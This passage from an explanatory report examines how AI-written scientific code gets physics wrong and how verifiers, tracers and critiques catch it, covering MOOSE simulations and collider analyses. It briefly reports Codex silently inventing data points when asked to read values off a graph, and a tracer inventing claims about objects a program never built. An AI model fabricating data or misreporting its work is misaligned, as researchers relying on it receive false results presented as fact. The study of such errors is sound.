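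Bhave and colleagues found this error through human review and extensive testing. A reviewer who knows that tritium cannot stay in a trap that no longer exists doesn't need the paper to see that a term is missing. Comparing the code with the paper would not reliably have found the error, since Claude had followed the paper. A dimension check would not have either, because leaving out a whole term does not affect the dimensions of the others. Expected values calculated from the same published equations would have shared the error.

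Measurements are a more independent check than a paper's equations, but one measured curve may not test every term. With the paper's parameters, most defects in this model survive until about 750 K, and most of the tritium escapes below that temperature. The researchers later adjusted eight parameters to match the measured curve, which reduced the error from 23.1 to 9.2 percent. If the term had still been missing, this fitting might have partly hidden the omission.

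Someone also has to copy the measurements correctly. For a second material, the researchers asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, so the researchers eventually read the graph by hand.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and replace a paper's unusual method with a more familiar one. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the computations in 30 physics papers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 percent for understanding the method but only 21 percent for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers. Newer models have surpassed all of those tested, but the types of error are still instructive.

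In a particle physics task, the agent switched to a modern form of the equations that uses a parameter κ. It then mistook the paper's k, which stands for the string tension, for κ. In a nuclear physics task, another program solved a simplified equation instead of the full set. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million. Checking only the total energy would have made the program look fairly accurate.

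When a paper left out a numerical detail, the agents usually filled the gap with a common default without checking that it suited the problem. The programs often ran without an error message, and Qiu and colleagues found that the agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause. In a task on laser pulses, the program omitted a step that puts data in the right order before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse from time zero to 500 femtoseconds earlier, outside the period the program recorded, so the output was practically zero throughout. Checking whether the output contained a pulse would have exposed the error.

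## Multiphysics simulations: reading the equations off the code

The physicists who supervised spectroxide found its fifth bug by reading an equation in the draft paper, after hundreds of tests had missed it. For some simulation software, a program can do this kind of reading. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for MOOSE, an open-source platform for multiphysics simulations, which model processes that affect one another, such as heat flow, fluid flow and the deformation of a solid. The verifier works out which equations a MOOSE input file contains and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation or using a language model. In the collider study in the next section, by contrast, a language model writes the reconstruction.

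Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of a substance diffusing through a plate with a round hole. They made five changes, one at a time: they let the edge of the hole absorb the substance instead of blocking it, left out the source, made a varying diffusivity uniform, solved for the steady state instead of the change over time, and changed the starting concentrations. All five simulations ran to completion and produced smooth, plausible pictures. Convergence shows that MOOSE has solved a system of equations, but that system may not be the one the user wanted.

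### How a MOOSE file states an equation

Take water seeping through a block of porous rock, with high pressure on the left and none on the right. By Darcy's law, the water flows at a speed of K/μ times the pressure gradient, where K is the permeability of the rock and μ the viscosity of the water. No water appears or disappears inside the block, so the steady pressure p satisfies:

−∇·((K/μ)∇p) = 0

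The finite element method does not enforce this at every point. It multiplies the equation by a weighting function ψ, integrates over the block, and requires the result to be zero for every ψ it uses. Integration by parts turns the result into one integral over the volume and one over the surface, where n is the outward direction:

∫ ∇ψ·(K/μ)∇p dV − ∫ ψ (K/μ)∇p·n dA = 0

A MOOSE file lists the pieces of this sum. An object called a kernel adds a volume integral, and boundary-condition objects (BCs) set what happens at the surface:

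```
[Kernels]
  [seepage]
    type = DarcyFluxPressure
    variable = pressure
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [high_side]
    type = DirichletBC        # fixes the value
    variable = pressure
    boundary = left
    value = 1e6               # Pa
  []
  [low_side]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = pressure
    boundary = right
    value = 0
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [rock]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = conductivity # K/mu
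    prop_values = 1e-9
  []
[]
```

The file does not mention the top and bottom of the block. If a surface has no boundary object, the equations omit its surface integral, which makes it act as an impermeable wall. That is correct here, but a boundary that the author forgot would also become a wall. Without the `low_side` object, the right side would be impermeable too, the pressure would be one million pascals everywhere, and no water would flow.

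A wrong coefficient can be even harder to see. If the block is one metre long, the water moves at 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.001 m/s. If a model writes 1 instead of 10⁻⁹ for the conductivity, a plot of the pressure will still show the correct straight line falling from left to right, because a constant factor cancels from the equation, but the speed calculated from the pressure will be a billion times too high.

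### Building and comparing physics contracts

Song and colleagues call the verifier's description of a problem a physics contract. The verifier builds one from the code and compares it with a reference contract in four steps:

1. **Read the file.** A lookup table translates each kernel into a type of term, such as diffusion or reaction. For each term, the contract records the variable, the coefficient, any other variables involved, the material properties and the region where the term applies. It also lists the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem is steady or changes over time, the size of the domain and the time span. Objects missing from the table go on a list of unrecovered items.
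2. **Normalise both contracts.** Two diffusion terms with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 become one with a coefficient of 1. In simple diffusion problems, an explicit no-flux condition disappears, since leaving it out means the same thing. So does an initial value of zero, MOOSE's default. In a steady problem, the verifier ignores the solver's starting guess.
3. **Match the items.** The verifier pairs variables by name or, if the names differ, by the terms in their equations. It doesn't guess when two variables have the same kinds of terms, as two chemicals that both diffuse and decay would. It then pairs terms and conditions one to one, choosing the pairing with the least serious violations.
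4. **Mark each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved.** Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. A missing or extra item is normally a violation. A check is unresolved if the verifier cannot recover a value or if two formulas are not identical as text, so `2*x` and `x+x` would be unresolved.

Because of the unresolved category, a file with even one unrecognised object can never count as fully satisfied. This guards against the kind of false proof that the audit tool for the steel controllers produced when it could not translate a line of code.

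To test the verifier, Song and colleagues made 23 kinds of change to 220 MOOSE files written by experts. Some were harmless, such as renaming a variable, reordering the file or splitting a term in two. None of the 962 harmless rewrites changed the verifier's verdict. A simpler comparison of objects and parameters would have flagged 742 of them, all except those that only reordered the file.

They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 in the right place, left nine unresolved, and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18, which were all deletions. When the researchers ran a sample in MOOSE, all 77 rewrites gave the same solution as before, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful changes gave a different one.

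This is strong evidence that the comparison works on the kinds of file tested. It is weaker evidence that the lookup table is right, because a wrong entry would affect both contracts in the same way. The MOOSE runs partly check the table.

### How often runnable code has the wrong physics

The 220 expert files belong to MooseBench, a benchmark that pairs each file with a request in ordinary scientific language. The requests cover heat conduction, flow through porous materials, elastic and plastic deformation, and pattern formation in materials.

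In the first set-up, three models wrote a file directly from each request, with no chance to run or revise it. In the second, each model extracted a contract from the request, then wrote the file with the contract in view, and a fixed program corrected object and parameter names. A file counted as "runnable" if MOOSE finished, started solving before the first error, or ran for two seconds without an error.

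| Model | Set-up | Runnable (of 220) | With a violation | Unresolved checks only | Fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Direct | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Contract first | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Contract first | 78 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 17 |
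| GPT-6 Luna | Contract first | 110 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Contract first | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Contract first | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, almost never produced a runnable file.

Running a file to completion was not a much better check. Of the 348 runnable files from the direct set-up, 272 ran to completion, and 39 to 56 percent of those violated the reference, depending on the model. Writing the contract first hardly changed GPT-5.4's violation rate. The newer GPT-6 Sol had a higher rate than GPT-5.4, while GPT-6.1 Terra's was about half as high, and Terra produced the largest number of fully correct files.

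GPT-5.4 in the first set-up and the GPT models in the second ran with reasoning switched off, and no model could consult documentation or test its code. An agent without these restrictions would probably do better, although agents in the finite element study in the previous section also submitted wrong programs after testing them.

### Do the violations change the solution?

Song and colleagues chose 98 of the requests in advance, ran the files from all three direct models for those requests, and compared the solutions with those from the expert files. They measured the error as the size of the difference divided by the size of the expert solution. A solution that is zero everywhere scores 1, and the expert solution with its sign reversed scores 2.

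| | Comparable files | Median error | Error above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 63 | 1.93 | 56 |
| Fully satisfied | 48 | 0.000037 | 6 |

A typical file with a violation therefore gave an answer that was wrong by about twice the size of the answer. One violation was a false alarm. The model had rewritten the equation for a stretched elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion equation, which the verifier did not recognise. In another file, the model set the diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores. This was a real mistake, but it did not affect the result because the concentration was uniform and nothing diffused.

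Two fully satisfied files were off by about 100 percent, and the expert files for the same problems were also flawed. In both problems, the substance reacts within a layer about 0.3 mm thick. The experts' meshes had spacings of 5 mm and 2.5 mm, and the models' meshes had spacings of 2 mm and 1 mm, all too coarse to resolve the layer. When a request doesn't specify the mesh size, the model's choice is an unstated assumption, which the verifier will miss because it does not check the mesh.

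Only 120 of the 294 files could be compared. Most of the others failed or did not yield the same variables, but 29 used a different domain or time span. A file that consistently used millimetres instead of metres would be in that group. The verifier compares numbers literally, so it would flag such a file even if its physics were correct. The low false-alarm rate among the 63 files therefore may not hold for all the violations.

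### Telling departures from filled gaps

The direct models produced 180 runnable files with a violation. Song and colleagues sorted them by what was wrong, and many had several kinds of error:

| Violation in | Sonnet 4.6 (59 files) | GPT-5.4 (66) | DeepSeek V4 Flash (55) | Total (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coefficient | 18 | 46 | 40 | 104 |
| A boundary condition | 33 | 28 | 22 | 83 |
| A missing or extra term | 16 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
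| An initial condition | 10 | 7 | 7 | 24 |
| Material behaviour | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Time regime or coupling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the domain or time span | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The table shows where the code differs from the expert file, but the cause of a difference depends on what the request specifies. One request specifies a 1 m by 1 m square, a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s, the conditions on all four sides, the starting concentration and the duration, so almost any difference from the expert's equations is a departure from the request. The instructions for the direct set-up also required the models to copy every stated value exactly and never replace one with 1.0, so a wrong coefficient is a departure wherever the request gave the number.

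Other requests specify less. In one, a membrane separates two regions with concentrations of 1 and 0, and the user wants the steady concentration in between. The request describes the diffusivity as uniform but gives neither its value nor the membrane's thickness. As in the Darcy example, a constant diffusivity cancels out, so any positive value gives the same profile. If the expert file uses MOOSE's plain diffusion kernel, the verifier records a coefficient of 1 and will mark a model's choice of 10⁻⁹ as a violation, even though it harmlessly fills a gap in the request.

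A more complex request is to simulate a tube in which chemical A turns into B, which turns into C. The request specifies all the diffusivities, reaction rates and boundary conditions, but not the initial concentrations. Zero is the natural reading and MOOSE's default, but a tube initially full of A would also fit the request.

Song and colleagues don't count how many violations concern something the request had specified. The requests state so much of the physics that many of the 180 files must depart from them, but the share is unknown. Anyone using such a verifier could find it by adding a column to the output that quotes the words in the request that determine each item. A cell would be empty where the request left a gap and the model filled it.

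*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a tool for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage that keeps a partial record of this kind. The tool combines a language model with fixed rules that build parts of the input for the simulator GEOS. When a rule fills in a missing value, the tool logs the value, its place in the file and the reason. It doesn't log values that the language model wrote, because nothing in the file shows whether the model took them from the request or supplied them itself. The tool separately checks whether an input is physically possible and whether it matches the request. A realistic permeability assigned to the wrong layer of rock passes the first check and fails the second.

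Factual errors need a third kind of comparison. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, both GPT and Claude models used a wrong equation in MOOSE for methane carried through a furnace by a stream of gas. The correct transport term is ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y the share of methane. Both assistants wrote ∇·(uY), which is only valid if the density is constant. In this furnace the gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 K, so its density falls about fourfold and it speeds up. Expanding the two versions shows the effect:

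- ∇·(ρuY) = ρu·∇Y + Y∇·(ρu) = ρu·∇Y, because the flow conserves mass and ∇·(ρu) is zero.
- ∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u, where ∇·u is positive because the gas expands.

The extra term Y∇·u acts as a sink. It reduced the methane to about 27 percent of its inlet value before any reaction was included, and the result looked just like methane being used up at a surface. A contract based only on the request "transport the methane with the gas" would not specify which form is right. The researchers fixed this by stating the correct term in the prompt and requiring that the share of methane stay uniform before the reaction was added.

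### Feedback from a mistaken specification

Ordinary users have no expert file to compare with, so for a repair experiment Song and colleagues had the verifier compare each file with the contract that the model had extracted from the request. Each model then revised the same first draft three separate times, once with each kind of feedback: a plain instruction to review the file against the request and the contract, MOOSE's log, or the verifier's list of differences. The list for one GPT-5.4 file, for example, included a diffusion coefficient for temperature that was 1 but should have been 30, and a separate entry for a heat-transfer boundary that the verifier could not read.

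The score is the share of checks satisfied against the expert reference, with more weight on serious errors:

| Model | Model's own contract | First draft | After self-check | After verifier's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.694 | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.661 | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.715 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.840 |
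| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.768 | 0.793 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.558 | 0.193 | 0.253 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.530 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 0.312 |

For the first three models, the verifier's list made the code worse than the first draft. Suppose a request specifies that a chemical decays and the code implements this correctly, but the extracted contract has the wrong sign. The verifier correctly reports that the code and the contract disagree. The model then edits the code to match the contract, and the amount of the chemical grows instead of decaying.

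In 28 of the 35 files that got worse for GPT-5.4 mini, and 30 of the 54 for GPT-5.4, the model introduced a new error by removing a reported difference. The self-check used the same contracts but led to this in at most two cases per model, probably because the models treated the contract less strictly. Running the code would not have shown that files had got worse, since slightly more files ran after the verifier's feedback than after the self-check.

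GPT-6 Luna's contracts were less accurate than its first drafts, which explains its result. But average accuracy does not explain every case. GPT-5.4 had the best contracts and its results still got worse, while GPT-5.4 mini's contracts were better than its code.

To test whether the mistaken contracts were the cause, the researchers corrected a third, two thirds and then all of the errors that they could match to the reference, and repeated the repairs from the same drafts:

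| Model | Feedback | No errors corrected | One third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Self-check | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | Verifier's list | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Self-check | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Verifier's list | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Self-check | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
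| GPT-6 Luna | Verifier's list | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.792 |

The self-check improved only a little, although the model was given the same corrected contract. The verifier's list improved at every step and ended up ahead for all three models. This is good evidence that the mistaken contracts caused the harm, and that a deterministic comparison uses a correct contract better than the model's own review.

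A sensible precaution is to have a person read the contract before the verifier uses it. The median contract in this experiment had only two entries to correct, and a list of terms and values is much easier to read than a MOOSE file. But Song and colleagues did not test human review, and someone who doesn't know the physics could miss the same errors the model missed.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) also found that the source of the feedback matters, in a study of much simpler code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for small Python functions, either from a short request or from the request plus a written list of rules. Tests written from the request alone rejected 33 percent of the functions that were already correct, while tests written with the rules rejected none. Without the rules, the model had to guess any behavior the request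 didn't specify, and a wrong guess could lead to a wrong repair. For example, one test required "1h 0m 0s" for a duration that the rules wrote as "1h". The researchers wrote and checked the rules themselves, so the study shows the benefit of a correct specification but doesn't show how to get one.

Feedback can also introduce errors when there is no separate specification. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, translate logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal languages. When the models criticised and revised their own translations, they broke 11.8 percent of the correct ones. Fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects in the problem with the number in the translation, reduced this to 1.3 percent. The researchers' system also rejected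 any revision that did not reduce the number of errors found. That rule alone would not have protected the MOOSE files, because an edit that follows a mistaken contract reduces the number of reported differences.

### When the reference is wrong

An expert reference can contain the same mistakes as a model's contract. Song and colleagues had to correct the signs of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their 220 expert files. MOOSE expects all the terms of an equation on one side, so a chemical A that decays at a rate k has the equation:

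∂A/∂t − D∇²A + kA = 0

The decay term is positive here. Someone thinking of the more familiar form, ∂A/∂t = D∇²A − kA, may well enter −k, which turns decay into growth. In a well-mixed tube with a rate of 1 per second, 37 percent of A should be left after one second, but the wrong sign gives 272 percent. The sign convention also varies within MOOSE, where a positive coefficient means consumption in the kernel `CoefReaction` and production in `MatReaction`.

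With the old references, the verifier would have marked a model's correct decay term as a violation. Running the simulations would have seemed to confirm the violation, because the model's solution would have differed greatly from the reference solution. So the finding that 56 of 63 violations changed the result by more than 1 percent shows that the violations matter numerically, but not that the references are right. All the figures above use the corrected reference files, which the researchers wrote and reviewed themselves, so some errors may remain.

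SciCode, the research-coding benchmark from the first section, had far more defects. Hu and colleagues classified 262, of which 192 caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions and only eight made a test too lenient. The 192 affected 58 of the 64 problems the team kept. The reviewers judged that 150 of these defects took specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics to recognise.

Simple checks could have caught some of the errors, though. The notes for one problem gave the capacitance of a light detector as ε/d, without the area of the plates, so the result was in farads per square metre instead of farads. The notes for a neutron star problem gave the mass in a thin shell as proportional to r³ instead of r², which also fails a dimension check. A dimension check cannot catch a wrong sign, such as the −2 that should have been +2 in a formula for a problem on light beams. Hu and colleagues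 confirmed the correct sign from the fact that only +2 gives a rotation that preserves lengths.

Boundary conditions, a common source of violations in MooseBench, also caused trouble here. The text of a heat-flow problem specified the temperature gradient along the outward direction at each edge, but the reference used the positive direction of the axis. The two gradients have opposite signs on some edges, so a model that followed the text failed.

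Hu and colleagues also regraded the models' old answers with the corrected tests. GPT-5.5's score rose from 160 to 200 correct subproblems out of 287. When it tried again with the corrected problem texts, it reached 273. So about a third of its gain came from the corrected tests, and the rest from the clearer problem texts and the fresh attempt together. The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro had solved the most problems in full on the original benchmark but came sixth on the corrected one.

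Five sets of reference values changed when the same reference code was run with newer versions of its software libraries. For four of the five, all four models that Hu and colleagues compared in detail went from failing to passing once the values were updated. The old values depended on an unstated assumption about which library versions a solution would use.

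## Collider analyses: comparing what was asked with what was computed

The MOOSE verifier can read equations off an input file because MOOSE builds them from a known set of objects. In ordinary Python, a programmer can define the same quantity in many ways, so a lookup table won't work. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, instead use language models to reconstruct what a program computes, and their system compares the result with the request. It can also look for ambiguous phrases in the request before any code exists. They tested it on programs that analyse particle collisions.

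At the Large Hadron Collider, two beams of protons collide inside detectors. The record of one collision, called an event, lists the particles that software has reconstructed from the detector's signals, such as electrons, muons, photons and taus (heavy, short-lived relatives of the electron). It also lists jets, which are narrow sprays of particles that come from a quark or gluon. If a jet probably came from a bottom quark, the software tags it as a b-jet. Each of these objects has a transverse momentum, pT, which is its momentum at right angles to the beams, measured in GeV. An angle φ gives its direction around the beams, and a number η describes how close its direction is to the beam line.

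An analysis program applies a series of conditions, called cuts, and keeps the events that pass. A cut might require two jets with a pT above 30 GeV. A veto is a cut that discards events containing a certain object. The program then counts the remaining events and draws histograms of their properties. Physicists search for new particles by comparing these counts with what known physics predicts, so a program that keeps the wrong events can give a wrong result without any visible error.

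### One event, two answers

The following request is a shortened version of one of Hammad and Nojiri's test cases, a search for Higgs bosons that decay into two taus:

- Select jets with pT > 30 GeV.
- Require at least two taus and two jets.
- Veto events with b-tagged jets.
- Plot the angle around the beam between the ditau system and the dijet system.

A ditau system is the two leading taus (those with the highest pT) treated as one object by adding their momenta. The dijet system is the same for jets. This event is invented for illustration:

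| Object | pT (GeV) | φ | b-tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau 1 | 60 | 0° | – |
| Tau 2 | 50 | 90° | – |
| Jet 1 | 80 | 270° | no |
| Jet 2 | 70 | 180° | no |
| Jet 3 | 22 | 300° | yes |

The request could mean that the veto applies to every jet in the event or only to the selected jets. Under the first reading, jet 3 triggers the veto and the program rejects the event. Under the second, the program accepts the event because jet 3 is too weak to be selected.

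It also doesn't specify when to fill the histogram. A program that fills it as soon as the angle is available will include this event even if the veto rejects it a few lines later, while one that waits until after the last cut will leave the event out.

The request asks for the angle between the two-tau system and the two-jet system. The taus' momenta add up to 60 along one axis and 50 along the other, which points to 40°. The jets' momenta add up to −70 and −80, which points to 229°. The systems are therefore 171° apart, while the leading tau and the leading jet are only 90° apart. A program that plots 90° departs from the request. The request doesn't specify the veto or the timing of the histogram, so the program's choices there fill gaps.

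All three differences appeared in Hammad and Nojiri's first tests, which used the open models Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 70B. One of four programs plotted the angle between the leading tau and the leading jet. One applied the veto only to selected jets, while another applied it to all jets. Some programs filled some histograms before the final cut and the rest after it.

Published analyses leave similar gaps. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the step from text to code with a passage that requires at least one photon above 100 GeV. The passage also forbids "the photon" from pointing along or directly opposite to the missing transverse momentum (the imbalance that invisible particles leave behind). The accompanying pseudocode checks only the leading photon. If a second energetic photon lies along the missing momentum, the pseudocode keeps the event, while a program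 that checked every photon would discard it.

Faroughy and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce ten results from four such papers. None reliably matched a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7, although the agents included Opus 4.7 itself and GPT-5.5, both of which newer models have since overtaken. The agents were better at the shape of a histogram than at its total, which depends on a product:

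expected events = size of the dataset × production rate × probability of the decay × fraction that passes the cuts

A wrong production rate multiplies every bar by the same factor, so the histogram still looks right.

### The CoLLM example

Hammad and Nojiri's system grew out of CoLLM, a tool they had built with a colleague. In a test of CoLLM, Llama 3.3 70B was given the same request repeatedly, and each program it wrote analysed the same file of 30,000 simulated events. The request was to find pairs of W bosons, one of which decays into two jets. It asked for at least two jets with pT above 30 GeV and η between −2.5 and 2.5, and later for a cut on the mass of "the two leading jets".

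Here are the event counts from three of the programs:

| Events after the cut on | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptons (electrons or muons) | 13,722 | 13,722 | 15,866 |
| Number of jets | 5,729 | 5,729 | 23,528 |
| Missing momentum | 3,935 | 3,935 | 21,031 |
| b-jets (veto) | 3,431 | 3,431 | 27,328 |
| Mass of the W that decays to a lepton | 2,943 | 2,943 | 10,823 |
| Mass of the two leading jets | 1,501 | 1,553 | 11,053 |
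| Distance between those jets | 1,334 | 1,381 | 17,052 |
| All cuts together | 1,334 | 1,381 | 1,381 |

Program A picked the two leading jets from those that had passed the earlier cut. Program B picked them from the whole event, including jets outside the η range. Of ten programs that applied the cuts in sequence, nine behaved like B and one like A. CoLLM's developers consider both correct, because the request doesn't specify which jets to choose from. Neither final count looks suspicious, although they differ by 47 events, or about 3.5 percent.

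Program B's choice is also hard to see in the code. The line with the cut calls `dijet_mass(event)`, and only that function's definition shows that it uses all the jets. The developers gave both programs, each about 300 lines long, to ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and asked why the counts differed. It identified the two different collections of jets as the reason.

Program C reached the same final count as B, but for the printed table it applied each cut separately to all 30,000 events. The request was for a "cutflow" but did not define the word.

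### Questions before the code exists

Hammad and Nojiri call their module for ambiguous requests the Golden Axe Oracle, after Aesop's fable in which a deity offers a woodcutter who has lost his axe first a golden one and then a silver one. The module takes as input the request, a list of available helper functions and a note on common ambiguities in collider analyses. It flags at most three phrases and gives, for each, the reason it matters, a question and two readings, a recommended one (the golden axe) and an alternative (the silver axe). For the veto above, the question might be whether to count b-jets among the selected jets or among all jets.

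The user may want neither of the two readings offered but a third, such as a veto on b-jets above 20 GeV. Even then, the user at least learns from the question that there is a choice. The question also comes before the model has committed to an answer, whereas the method in the next section has the model list its assumptions after writing the code.

The module often asks the wrong questions. In early tests without the collider-specific examples, several models produced 172 reports, of which 38 were useful, 79 partly useful and 55 off-target. ChatGPT made the first classification and the researchers reviewed it, but they did not record which version they had used. A later test ran Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ten times on each of seven requests. It flagged 208 phrases:

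| What the flagged phrase turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A choice the request really left open | 47 | 23% |
| A valid concern that needs more physics knowledge | 11 | 5% |
| A choice the request had already settled | 143 | 69% |
| An alternative with no basis in the request | 7 | 3% |

Ranking seems to be a large part of the problem. When Hammad and Nojiri removed the limit of three, the model listed about eight candidates per run. For the Higgs analysis, it listed the ambiguous b-jet veto in eight of ten runs. With the limit, the veto filled only two of the 30 places, and many of the others went to questions already answered in the request. A user who wants to catch such gaps may do better to read the longer list.

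### Code that runs at the first attempt

In the next stage, a model selects helper functions that suit the request, and a second call to the model writes the program. If the program crashes, a repair step receives the error message and edits the code. After repeated failures, the system writes a new program. Errors in a definition rarely cause a crash, so this loop will not find them.

For the main evaluation, Qwen3-14B wrote ten programs for each of five analyses: pairs of W bosons, pairs of top quarks, Higgs bosons that decay to two photons, a W with a Z boson, and the Higgs search with taus. All 50 programs ran at the first attempt. In four of the analyses, all ten programs kept the same number of events.

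The requested plot was a histogram of the top quark's mass from 100 to 250 GeV. Nine of the ten programs used this plotting range as a cut, which discarded about a third of the events and left 1,205. The tenth handled the range correctly and kept 1,777 events, but it did not store the masses, so its histogram was empty. Switching to a 32B model did not help, since all ten of its programs also used the range as a cut.

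Equal counts can also hide errors. The ten Higgs programs with taus agreed on the number of events, but all ten plotted the wrong angle. The angle appears only in a histogram, so it does not affect the count.

### Tracing quantities back to their source

The next stage, the tracer, is meant to show what the program really computes. It takes each item in the request, finds the matching code and follows the variables back to the event record. In the two-photon analysis, one item requires the leading photon to have a pT above 35 GeV. In simplified form, the tracer's chain for it is:

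`leading_photon` ← `photons_sorted` ← `photons` ← `get_photons(event)`

The tracer adds line numbers and a summary of how the program defines each object. In this example, a reader still has to open the code, because the trace shows that the program filters the photons and that it sorts `photons`, but doesn't make clear whether `photons` is the filtered list at that point. Programs A and B differed in the same way.

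Hammad and Nojiri audited the traces of all 50 programs, 1,303 items in total. GPT-5.6 Luna annotated the traces first, then people reviewed its annotations and made the final decisions. The audit found 28 invented statements, ten omissions and two other errors, or about 3 percent of the items. The scoring rules were fairly lenient. For example, one rule, applied 336 times, did not require the tracer to cite the plotting command for a histogram.

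Twenty of the inventions came from the Higgs analysis with taus. In all ten runs, the tracer reported that the program had built a ditau object and a dijet object when it had built neither. These claims disappeared when Qwen3-32B traced the same code. The other eight came from the top-quark program with the empty histogram, a fault the system did not correctly identify.

The audit scored some of the cuts separately, because programs often express a cut as a reason to skip an event:

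```python
if mt < 40 or mt > 120:
    continue      # skip this event
```

This code rejects events that meet the condition `mt < 40 or mt > 120`, so it keeps those with `mt` from 40 to 120. If the trace contains only the condition, a reader could think that the program keeps the events that meet it. Of 90 programs, the tracer gave the full meaning of the cut for 49, only the condition for 25, and only the name of the quantity for 15. The remaining program had no such cut.

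### Comparing the trace with the request

The last stage, the critique, receives the request, the code and the trace. It sorts its findings into six types:

- **Composite violation:** the program does not build or use a combined object, such as a ditau system, as requested.
- **Definition mismatch:** the program defines a quantity differently from the request.
- **Missing implementation:** the program leaves out something requested.
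- **Specification ambiguity:** the request allows more than one reading.
- **Extra behaviour:** the program does something that nobody requested.
- **Generator-induced bias:** the model that wrote the code introduced a bias of its own.

Each finding also has a severity mark, since some are harmless. In one two-photon program, the critique flagged the code for calculating the pair's transverse momentum from the separate photons instead of the combined object. Both methods give the same number, because the combined object's momentum is the sum of the photons' momenta, and the critique marked the finding as low severity. One finding from the Higgs analysis correctly noted that the request did not specify which jets the b-jet veto covered.

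Hammad and Nojiri then checked how often selected errors showed up in the trace and in the critique. "Revised" refers to a clearer version of the request that they wrote for the top-quark and tau analyses:

| Error | Programs with the error | Visible in the trace | Found by the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong angle in the tau analysis | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong angle, revised request | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
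| Wrong η limit for muons, revised request | 10 of 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Distance to the leading b-jet instead of the closest | 8 of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Plotting range used as a cut | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrequested cut on the distance to a b-jet, revised request | 3 of 10 | 0 | 1, and 1 in part |
| b-jets filtered out instead of the event vetoed, revised request (32B model) | 2 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

The critique found 21 of the 43 errors, but the errors are not independent. The researchers set the model to always pick the most probable next word, so the ten programs from the same request are often nearly identical. It is safer to conclude that the critique reliably found two of the six kinds of error in the table, the wrong angle and the wrong muon limit.

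The two unrequested cuts never appeared in the trace, probably because the tracer works through the items in the request and an extra cut matches none of them. The MOOSE verifier avoids this problem by starting from the code and marking any term without a counterpart as a violation. A similar check might work here, listing every place where the program discards an event and matching each one to a line in the request. The plotting range would then show up as a cut that nobody had requested.

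Rewriting the request prevented more errors than the critique found. In the revised tau request, the plotting instruction refers to the two systems as `ditau_obj` and `dijet_obj`, and the number of programs with the wrong angle fell from ten to one. With the revised top-quark request, the 32B model no longer confused the closest b-jet with the leading one. The plotting-range error also disappeared, but only because the revised request made 100 to 250 GeV an official cut, which made the programs' behaviour correct by definition. The revision also led Qwen3-14B to make two new errors: the wrong muon limit and the cut on the distance to a b-jet.

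### Would stronger models find more?

The evaluation covers five short analysis programs that all read the same simple data format. Hammad and Nojiri had tuned the tracer's instructions on examples in that format and revised two of the requests after seeing what went wrong, so the system may do worse on unfamiliar code. On the other hand, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are small models, far behind the best available.

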